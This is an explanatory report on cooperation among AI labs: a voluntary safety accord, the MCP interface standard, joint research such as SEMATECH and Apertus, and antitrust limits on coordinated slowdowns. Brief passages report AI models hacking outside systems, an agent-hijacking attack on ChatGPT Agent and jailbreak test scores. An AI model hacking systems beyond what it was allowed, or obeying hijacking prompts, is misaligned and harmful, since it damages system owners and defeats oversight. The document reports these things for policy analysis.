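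1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
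4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer could make safety warnings harder for executives to ignore, because the warnings would also go to a committee of the board. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

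The accord's main gap is enforcement. It names no auditors and isn't legally binding, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The companies accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Mascellino's account of the terms includes no deadline, no penalty, no level of risk at which a company must stop, and no requirement to publish what the auditors find. A company could apparently choose a lenient auditor, keep a bad report private and still claim to have complied.

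President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The four layers don't provide for that, because the audit reports go to a company's own board, not its rivals. In terms of the formula, private audits may make a lab more careful, but they do little to raise its rivals' trust in it. Publishing even a short verdict from each auditor would raise that trust more.

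Older industries show why enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, in nuclear power and chemicals. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. A government regulator monitors the programme and can impose serious penalties. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such regulator. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

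The AI accord is more like the chemical programme. But AI companies share one incentive with nuclear operators, since a serious accident at one company could bring strict regulation on all of them.

### How a common interface affects market power

Some shared standards affect competition much more than safety. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI models to tools such as calendars, databases and code repositories. The owner of a tool writes a small program, called a server, that lists the tool's functions in a standard format. An assistant reads the list and passes it to the model. When the model calls a function, the assistant sends the request to the server and gives the model the result.

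Without a shared standard, connecting 5 assistants to 20 tools could take 5 × 20 = 100 separate connectors. With a standard, each assistant and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25 implementations.

A common interface matters most for small developers. If every assistant needed its own connectors, toolmakers would write them first for the assistant with the most users. More tools would attract more users, and AI could acquire the network effects that helped one or a few firms dominate earlier platform markets. With a common interface, a newcomer's assistant can use existing servers from its first day. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025.

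Customers benefit too, though less than you might expect from the number of servers. Suppose a company changing models would spend $200,000 on rebuilding connectors and another $300,000 on rewriting instructions, testing for errors and training staff. A common interface could remove most of the first cost but almost none of the second, making switching up to 40% cheaper. Customers who can switch more easily may also move to the best model sooner, which helps whichever lab is ahead at the time.

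Anthropic had a good reason to give MCP away, because Claude needed access to other companies' software. Its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, even though Anthropic could have changed it to suit itself. That December, Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

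Handing MCP to a new foundation made it harder for Anthropic to take the protocol back, but Anthropic kept some influence. The foundation's board controls the budget, while the protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions. At the time of the handover, the rules let the lead maintainers, who had created the protocol at Anthropic, veto changes.

A company with enough users can also influence a standard by adding to it. In October 2025, OpenAI launched a way to run interactive apps inside ChatGPT, which built on MCP but added its own features. A month later, OpenAI, Anthropic and the developers of an independent project proposed a shared version of those features, and OpenAI's additions became available to everyone.

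Shared standards don't always work out so well. In the 1990s, Microsoft gave developers tools for the programming language Java that produced programs that ran properly only on Windows. An American appeals court found in 2001 that Microsoft had deceived developers about this.

A common interface standard weakens the market power that comes from incompatible technology, but it does little about the power that comes from owning a popular product, because the owner can still refuse access. OpenAI still decides which apps appear in ChatGPT's directory, and Meta was able to block rival chatbots from WhatsApp regardless of the protocol they used.

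### What joint work has changed

MCP has had the clearest practical effect, though mainly a commercial one. It has also created shared weaknesses. In July 2025 the security company JFrog found a critical flaw in an MCP add-on with more than 437,000 downloads. A single update from the developer fixed the flaw for every assistant that relied on the add-on.

There is much less evidence that joint safety work has changed a model. The cross-testing could not have delayed the models it covered, because they were already on sale. When OpenAI published its results in late August 2025, it said its new model, GPT-5, had improved on flattery, false statements and resistance to misuse. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, weeks after Anthropic finished testing the older models, so most of the improvement probably came from work already under way.

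Government testers have a better-documented success. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Like the rival lab, the testers couldn't force OpenAI to act, but they had found specific faults in a product on sale, which are much easier to fix than a general tendency to help with misuse.

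The Frontier Model Forum may have prompted similar repairs in private. Its public output is mostly documents, such as reports on how to assess dangerous abilities, and no member is publicly known to have delayed a release because another member warned it. AILuminate has produced grades, but no lab is known to have held back a model because of a bad grade.

The accord is too recent to judge fairly, though some of the changes around it clearly have other causes. OpenAI announced the day before the signing that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei writes that the accord called for steps similar to using embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already committed to doing. A better test will be whether a company that had no outside auditor in September appoints one, and whether that auditor ever stops or delays a release.

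### Whether standards shut out small companies

Large companies can write standards that their smaller competitors can't afford. Suppose the accord's four layers cost $20 million a year. That would be about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025, but over 5% of Z.ai's annualized spending on research compute early that year. A start-up with a budget of $20 million could not afford them. The six companies that signed the accord will also meet regularly to develop standards, but start-ups and universities are not parties to it.

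The usual reply is that the accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it does not apply to a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model. A company that can pay for frontier training can probably pay for an audit, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its maker is small. Shared standards can also save small companies money, because they can use public test questions instead of designing their own, and one MCP server instead of a dozen connectors.

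This reply is convincing as long as the expensive requirements apply only to the most capable models. It weakens if customers start demanding the same audits from every supplier, or if the large companies define good practice to suit their own products. Meta and Nvidia both release open-weight models, so they have reason to resist rules that treat open release as inherently unsafe. Universities have no such representative for research models. In AILuminate's first published results, the only model graded "poor" was OLMo, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built for research. A hospital would be right not to use it as a chatbot, but a rule that kept every "poor" model off the market would also take it away from researchers who study how models work.

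## Jointly funded research and foundation models

Rivals can go beyond sharing tests and interfaces and fund research together, which can save each company from paying for the same experiments. With enough public money, a joint project could also give universities and smaller countries a foundation model of their own. The best-studied precedent comes from chip making.

### SEMATECH

In 1987, 14 American chip makers that were losing ground to Japan, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. Its budget was about $200 million a year. The Defense Department paid roughly half, and members paid the rest through dues of 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The National Academies put the government's total contribution at about $850 million.

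The limits on dues favoured large companies. A firm with $50 million in sales paid 2% of that in dues, while a firm with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Smaller chip makers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

SEMATECH could not sell chips, so members shared what they knew about manufacturing but not about their products. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from members, usually for 6 to 30 months. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* describes how members compared about 50 measures of factory performance anonymously, so that each company could recognize only its own figures. One member found that it paid more for electricity than any other and used the data to negotiate a lower price.

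At first, SEMATECH concentrated on research by the chip makers. In 1989 it turned to manufacturing equipment because progress in chips depended heavily on machines and materials, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. By 1991 about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Better machines helped every member without requiring any of them to reveal how it made its chips.

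Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH now gave cash to suppliers instead of developing processes for more advanced chips. SEMATECH invested $75 million in one supplier, GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuits, but GCA closed anyway.

### What a fall in research spending means

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each company's age, its past spending, and industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership cut a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales. The members in their sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, and would have spent about $300 million more without SEMATECH.

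A fall in research spending could be good or bad. Suppose three companies each plan to spend $10 million on testing the same machine. If they pay for one test together and share the results, their total spending falls by $20 million and they learn just as much. But if they plan to test three different machines, and two of them cancel their tests in the hope of using the third company's results, spending also falls by $20 million and they learn less.

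Irwin and Klenow thought less duplication was the better explanation. If SEMATECH had mainly committed its members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, their spending should have risen by up to 1% of sales.

Their model also gives a rough idea of how useful the joint research was. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches it, the joint budget is 28% of one member's sales. If each joint dollar replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total spending changes by

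(1 − 28θ)% of sales.

A fall of 1.4% implies that θ is about 0.09, so each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced 9 cents of research at each member, or about $1.20 across all 14.

The estimate is unreliable. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. One of the main figures was about 100 times too large. After they added 46 companies and five years of data, the margins of error were still large, and the results still depended on which companies and years they included. Their data suggested that SEMATECH had reduced members' spending somewhat, but they argued that this could not show what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved a subsidy.

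They also questioned the assumption that joint research simply replaces a company's own. If two companies share the cost of the early steps, each may find it worthwhile to start a later project it would otherwise have rejected. Joint research would then lead to more private research.

American chip makers had regained the world lead by 1992, but SEMATECH was only one possible reason. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful came later. In July 1994 its board voted to continue without federal money, according to *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, its final report to the Defense Department. Members then paid more than before, as Flamm and Wang point out. They evidently thought it was worth the money, although that doesn't show whether taxpayers got good value.

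### Public language models

SEMATECH improved the tools its members used and left them to develop their own products. A foundation model is much closer to what AI labs sell, so the labs have less reason to build one together. Governments and universities have paid for most of the joint models so far.

BLOOM was the first large example. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released it in July 2022. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The model covered 46 human languages and had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old. Later that year, Stanford University's HELM comparison ranked BLOOM well below OpenAI's best model.

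Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the largest version has 70 billion parameters and took 6.74 × 10^24 operations to train. That compute is about a tenth of what Epoch AI's estimates imply for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

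Apertus is more open than most open-weight models because its makers also published the training code, intermediate versions of the model, and the means to rebuild the training data. They excluded websites from this data if the owners had told AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the pages were copied before the owners objected. The licence allows commercial use, according to Swisscom (2025).

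In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and sound and reason before it answers. According to Lavrovsky (2026), the team trained the original models further, bringing the total for the largest one from 15 trillion to 17 trillion tokens. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads in the first year but says weaknesses on important tasks still make Apertus less competitive. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and the project knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

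OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brings together 20 European universities, companies and computing centres. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, a little over half of it from the EU, and it also has time on public supercomputers. It aims to produce open models for all the EU's official languages. In 2025 it helped to release 38 small single-language models that researchers can use to compare training data.

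| Project | Compute | Model size | Openness | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | About 3.9 × 10^23 operations | 176 billion parameters | Weights and code, with a ban on listed harmful uses | Well below OpenAI's best |
| Apertus, 2025 | 6.74 × 10^24 operations | 8 and 70 billion parameters | Weights, code and data recipes, for almost any use | Strong among fully open models, far behind GPT-5 |
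| OpenEuroLLM, first models, 2025 | Shares of public supercomputers | About 2 billion parameters each | Weights, code and data | Research tools, not rivals to the leaders |

### Gigafactories and a "CERN for AI"

European governments are now planning on a much larger scale. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* by the news agency Xinhua.

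When the Commission first proposed gigafactories in 2025, it wanted each to have about 100,000 advanced chips. If all seven were that size, and each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, together they would match 1.75 million H100s. OpenAI alone used about that much computing power at the end of 2025. The gigafactories would open later and divide their chips among many companies and researchers.

Others want a single institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could easily afford alone. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations proposed a European laboratory for advanced and trustworthy AI that would cost about €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. The European Commission's pilot project RAISE, which coordinates AI research for science, is far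 smaller and began in November 2025 with €107 million.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. The table shows how long each project's budget would last at that rate, assuming a euro is worth $1.15. The cost for Apertus is an estimate based on 6 million chip-hours at $1.95 each.

| Project | Cost | Equivalent Anthropic spending |
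|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, computing grant | €3 million | 45 minutes |
| Apertus, main training run | $12 million | Under 3 hours |
| OpenEuroLLM, three years | €37.4 million | About 10 hours |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Just over a day |
| Seven gigafactories | €30 billion | About 10 months |
| Proposed CERN for AI, first three years | €30–35 billion | 10 to 12 months |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the public projects because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, and universities pay many of their researchers from other budgets. But even if only half of Anthropic's spending went on research and training, the gap would still be enormous for every public project that has produced a model.

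### What a smaller budget can achieve

A public model on these budgets can't match the leading companies' models. In EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the Swiss project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models". The gigafactories could supply enough chips to try to compete, but someone would still have to assemble a research team, pay for years of experiments, and persuade the other users to give up their share of the chips.

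Independent research suffers much less from the gap. The Apertus team trained its model with the Goldfish objective, which skips some words when scoring the model's predictions so that the model can't easily memorize a passage. In a test, the model rarely repeated texts word for word, even when the team had included them up to 128 times in the training data. Outsiders can examine how this result came about because the training materials are public, which isn't the case for Claude or GPT-6. But a weak model is little help in studying dangers that appear only in strong ones, such as agents that break into other companies' computers.

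Supporting neglected languages is another realistic aim. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. The team also prepared training examples in Romansh, a Swiss language with only tens of thousands of speakers. No company is likely to earn much from Romansh, so public money can make a difference there even if the leading models are better overall. Others can also extend the work, as Singapore's SEA-LION project did by adapting Apertus, among other models, for Southeast Asian languages.

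It is less clear whether a public model gives governments more bargaining power. Suppose a ministry values a commercial assistant at €10 million a year and a public model at €6 million, and that running the public model costs €1 million. The ministry would pay at most €5 million for the commercial assistant. But if a Chinese or American company gives away a model that is worth €8 million to the ministry and costs the same to run, the ministry would pay at most €3 million, with or without the public model.

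Apertus would matter more if those companies stopped publishing weights, or if the ministry couldn't accept their models for legal or security reasons. Governments have to keep paying for new versions if it is to remain a useful fallback.

Public projects also have fewer users to learn from. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), the Apertus researchers first got direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. OpenAI has had such feedback on ChatGPT since 2022.

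### Who decides and who pays

SEMATECH's members chose its research. Company representatives filled its board, apart from one government official who couldn't vote, and the government gave grants instead of contracts with fixed targets. CSIS credits this arrangement with letting SEMATECH change direction quickly. But critics expected small members to have little influence. A board of leading AI labs would also have little reason to fund support for Romansh or a strong free competitor to their own products. A public board could choose to fund both, although governments might spread the money across countries to please everyone instead of spending it where it would do the most good.

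Who may use a model affects who will pay for it. Suppose an open model costs €20 million and is worth €5 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain €50 million, but each can download the model without paying, so each would prefer that the others pay. A government can solve this by funding the model with taxes. Other countries still benefit for free, which Switzerland seems to accept.

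SEMATECH dealt with free-riding by charging compulsory dues and giving members early access to new equipment. At first, equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. After strong criticism, SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991 and gave members only the right to buy first, which put them six to nine months ahead.

The same rule would be much harsher in AI, because models lose their value so quickly that a newcomer outside the club would get one only when it was nearly obsolete. Even where competition law allowed such a club, it could strengthen the companies already ahead.

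Members of a consortium that charges compulsory dues can still compete with each other. SEMATECH's members did most of their research on their own throughout. If AI labs joined a common project on similar terms, they could learn from it and keep building their own frontier models.

### Whether a joint project makes the race safer

A joint project reduces the number of competitors only if it replaces their separate efforts. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an extreme version, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Governments would ban everyone else in the world from developing the most advanced AI. The ban would end the race if governments could enforce it, but it would also create a monopoly, whose dangers include hidden flaws and abuse of power.

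A European laboratory without such a ban would become one more competitor if it got close to the frontier, and in most race models more competitors mean more danger. A public laboratory has no shareholders, so its supporters could argue that it can be careful, but governments could still push it to hurry if they feared falling behind the United States or China. Apertus avoids this problem because it is too far behind to put pressure on other developers.

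Sharing discoveries can also remove the prize for being first, as Gan's model shows, but only if every leading lab shares. If a European laboratory published everything while Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret, the two companies could use its discoveries and keep their lead. The race would then continue, possibly faster than before.

Publishing a model's weights creates a different danger, because nobody can recall them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested models with prompts that people had written to get around safeguards, where a lower score is safer. The largest Apertus model scored 36%, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 42% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 10%. The team also tested Apertus by hand for problems such as help with weapons, and found nothing that justified delaying its release.

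Ibrahim (2026) notes in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* that open models can help defend computer systems, but that criminals can use the same abilities to attack them. Apertus probably adds little to this danger today, because attackers can already download much stronger models from Moonshot and others. A joint laboratory that spent €30 billion and published a frontier model would add far more.

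Such a laboratory could keep its strongest weights in a secure facility, let approved researchers study them there, and publish only its safety methods and test results. Outsiders would lose some of the freedom that Apertus gives them, and companies inside the project would again have an advantage over those outside. These drawbacks are reasonable to accept for a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, but there is no good reason to accept them for a model like Apertus.

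## Competition law and rules that protect incumbents

Labs that share research or agree to slow down still compete for the same customers, so competition law limits what they may agree to. The law stops a leading company from shutting out its rivals, which tends to keep more labs competing. It also stops rivals from agreeing not to compete, which can keep labs from agreeing to slow down together.

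In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, though having a monopoly is not itself illegal. A lab that won every customer by building the best model would not break the law, but one that paid cloud companies to refuse chips to its rivals might. Section 1 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and the Clayton Act lets the government challenge mergers that would harm competition.

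### Why a joint slowdown is riskier than shared tests

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se. In those cases, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm to competition, and the companies can't defend themselves by showing they meant well.

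Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint slowdown could count as a limit on output, because it takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Suppose four labs each spend $4 billion a year on research, mostly to keep up with one another. If all four agree to halve that, they save $8 billion a year in total and none loses customers to the others, but their users wait longer for better models. Labs could sign the same agreement whether they wanted only to save money or feared a disaster.

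Labs that share test results, by contrast, still decide for themselves what to build and when to sell it. The table follows Felstead's analysis, which draws on four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in 2023.

| What the labs do | Legal risk in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety tests or accident reports | Low | The rule of reason probably applies, if the labs leave out prices and launch dates |
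| One lab pauses by its own choice | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, and a failed test at one lab pauses similar work at all of them | Uncertain | The contracts are separate but work like a joint limit on output |
| Labs sign a contract to pause together | High | A court could find it illegal per se |
| A law requires every lab to pause | None under Section 1 | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

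Outside checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause more credible, but they would also help prove that the labs had an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. A pause that began only when a model failed a test would also be much narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered both safe and unsafe work.

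Calling a deal a collaboration doesn't protect it from antitrust law. American Airlines and JetBlue coordinated their flights in an alliance that Kallay described as a de facto merger (*Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay Delivers Virtual Remarks*, 2025). A court ordered them to unwind it, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear American's appeal.

### Exceptions for joint research

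The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of some joint work. Congress passed the first version in 1984, three years before chip makers formed SEMATECH. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government in advance can limit the damages they would owe if they lost. If a court found that an agreement between AI labs had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, which courts normally triple to $360 million. Labs that had notified the government under the act would owe only the $120 million.

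Felstead thinks joint safety tests would probably qualify but a pause might not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. The protection also applies only to ventures with a contract, so it may not cover informal cooperation.

Labs also used to have official guidelines on collaboration. Under these guidelines, issued in 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC generally left collaborations alone if the partners had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could replace theirs. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because the guidelines didn't address technologies such as AI, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance, according to a submission published by the Mercatus Center.

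A lab can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Neither guidelines nor letters stop customers or state governments from suing.

EU law has a broader exception. Article 101(3) of the EU's treaty allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions:

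- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts competition no more than necessary.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. A pause on dangerous models would have a better chance under this reasoning than under the engineers' case, although a long halt by every leading lab might not leave enough competition to qualify.

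A separate EU regulation automatically clears many joint research projects by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, unless they agree to limit output. ChatGPT alone had about 46% of the AI assistant market in May 2026, so the leading labs would probably have to justify a joint project under the four conditions.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay on pacing, Dario Amodei asked the government to help the labs talk to one another, for example with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that the labs could begin without an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

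Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that month that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Ferguson doesn't oppose all collaboration, though. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on collaboration.

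By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request as a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That goes much further than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay, which would let labs compare evidence of danger while each still chose its own speed.

The administration accuses the leaders of "moat-digging", meaning that they want to protect themselves from competitors. A slowdown by the leaders alone would protect them poorly, because it would give Meta and the Chinese labs a better chance of catching up. The charge is more convincing if the leaders also get rules that hold back everyone else.

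An AI lab can ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption without contradicting itself, since a lab that feared a disaster might not want to wait for Congress. With regulation, the government sets the pace, while an exemption leaves that decision to companies that could save billions by slowing down together.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs live in Florida and California.

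*Buist v. Anthropic* is unusual because the alleged agreement was mostly public. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) summarizes the complaint. Within about an hour of the essay's publication, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis also voiced support. The plaintiffs add that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July, and that OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

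The plaintiffs claim that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If competition would have made a $20 subscription worth $25 to a customer by next year, and the slowdown leaves it worth $22, the customer loses $3 a month. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

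The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything. The working group may be better evidence than the public posts, depending on what its members discussed. Jointly lobbying for a new law is generally legal, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to it.

Proving harm will also be hard. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, although this doesn't show how fast progress would have been without the alleged agreement. A company is free to delay its own model, but the plaintiffs could argue that Anthropic's six-week training delay was its side of a deal.

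The suit appears to be at an early stage as of early December. Levine's last update, on 3 October, listed no settlement and no certified class, meaning the court hadn't yet let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers. The companies had until 14 or 15 October to respond, and the first case conference is due on 23 December. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a concrete reason to advise against talking to rivals about speed.

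### Exemption, guidance or neither

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether labs need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

At least one respondent was open to an exemption, warning of "a slippery slope" if labs coordinated without an exemption or guidance. Felstead makes a fuller case for two narrow changes to the law. Congress could extend the research act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as they were transparent, temporary and open to review. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute, a think tank, has drafted a similar bill for AI that would still let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

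Some experts in the Chamber's survey who supported guidance distrusted Congress. One feared that new technology could make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance. The same expert objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because they might then weigh other political goals too. Another said industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

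Some respondents wanted neither. One thought a standard-setting body could deal with safety under existing law, and another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance because the labs' incentives had proved inadequate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership.

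Guidance would help most with testing and accident reports, which already carry fairly little legal risk. It wouldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Labs that want to slow down together need a law, preferably one that sets the same limit for every lab rather than an exemption. The government would then choose the pace and could punish a lab that exceeded it, an arrangement close to the common rule in Gan's race model. Congress may not pass such a law soon, but that is a weak reason to let the companies set the limit themselves.

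### Who regulators are investigating

Regulators are paying more attention to the companies that supply and distribute AI than to the labs with the best models. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, gave one reason in March 2026, when he said that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). The main American cases in Bologa (2026), *AI Antitrust*, concern chips and access to open models:

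- The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, whose processor designs other chip companies need, is using that control to gain an advantage as it begins to compete with them in data centres.
- The Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models. Nvidia could steer those developers towards its own chips and software.

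European regulators are also examining the Hugging Face deal, although the company's annual revenue of about $150 million is too small to trigger a normal EU review. Nvidia has challenged the Commission's power to review its purchase of another small company, Israel's Run:ai, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December. A win for Nvidia could make it easier for large companies to buy AI start-ups that don't yet have much revenue.

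The Commission has also intervened against Meta for blocking rival chatbots on WhatsApp. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest digital companies.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can write rules for a company that it finds to have "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave Google this status in search, and the designation covers the AI answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of those answers without leaving the search results. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the authority had recommended that it consider the same status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

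Antitrust cases often move more slowly than the markets they concern. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. By then, ChatGPT had become a major competitor. The order did cover AI, barring Google from signing exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets. Rules that apply in advance work faster, but regulators may write them to prevent harms that never occur.

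### What the remedies would do to prices and safety

**Interoperability** means making a company's products work with those of its rivals. A regulator could require WhatsApp to accept other chatbots, or require a company to export what its assistant has learned about a user. Customers could then switch more easily, which would put downward pressure on prices and help them leave a lab whose agents behaved badly. But an agent with access to someone's messages and bank account can do a lot of damage, so every new connection needs security checks. A platform should be able to reject an unsafe agent, as long as it applies the same test to its own agents.

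**Separating cloud and model businesses** would remove a conflict of interest. Gail Slater, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through prices or access to compute. Suppose a cloud company can earn $1 billion by renting chips to an outside lab, but would earn $1.5 billion more from its own models if that lab had no chips. It would refuse to rent the chips, whereas a cloud company with no models of its own would rent them for the $1 billion.

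Separation could therefore help more labs compete and so lower prices, but in most race models, additional close rivals make the race more dangerous. Separation could also leave Google DeepMind dependent on sales and outside investors instead of Google's advertising profits, and a lab short of money has more reason to hurry. However, a cloud company without its own lab would have less reason to oppose government checks on who uses its chips.

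**Non-discriminatory access** would let a company keep both businesses but require it to offer similar customers the same terms. This would be less disruptive than a break-up, though regulators would have to check whether outside labs got chips as quickly as the company's own researchers. The rule would also make it harder to offer the most careful lab a discount on compute, and a large enough discount can make a race safer. If the rule also covered access to models, it would need a safety exception. Otherwise, a customer that Anthropic suspected of planning cyberattacks could demand the same access as everyone else.

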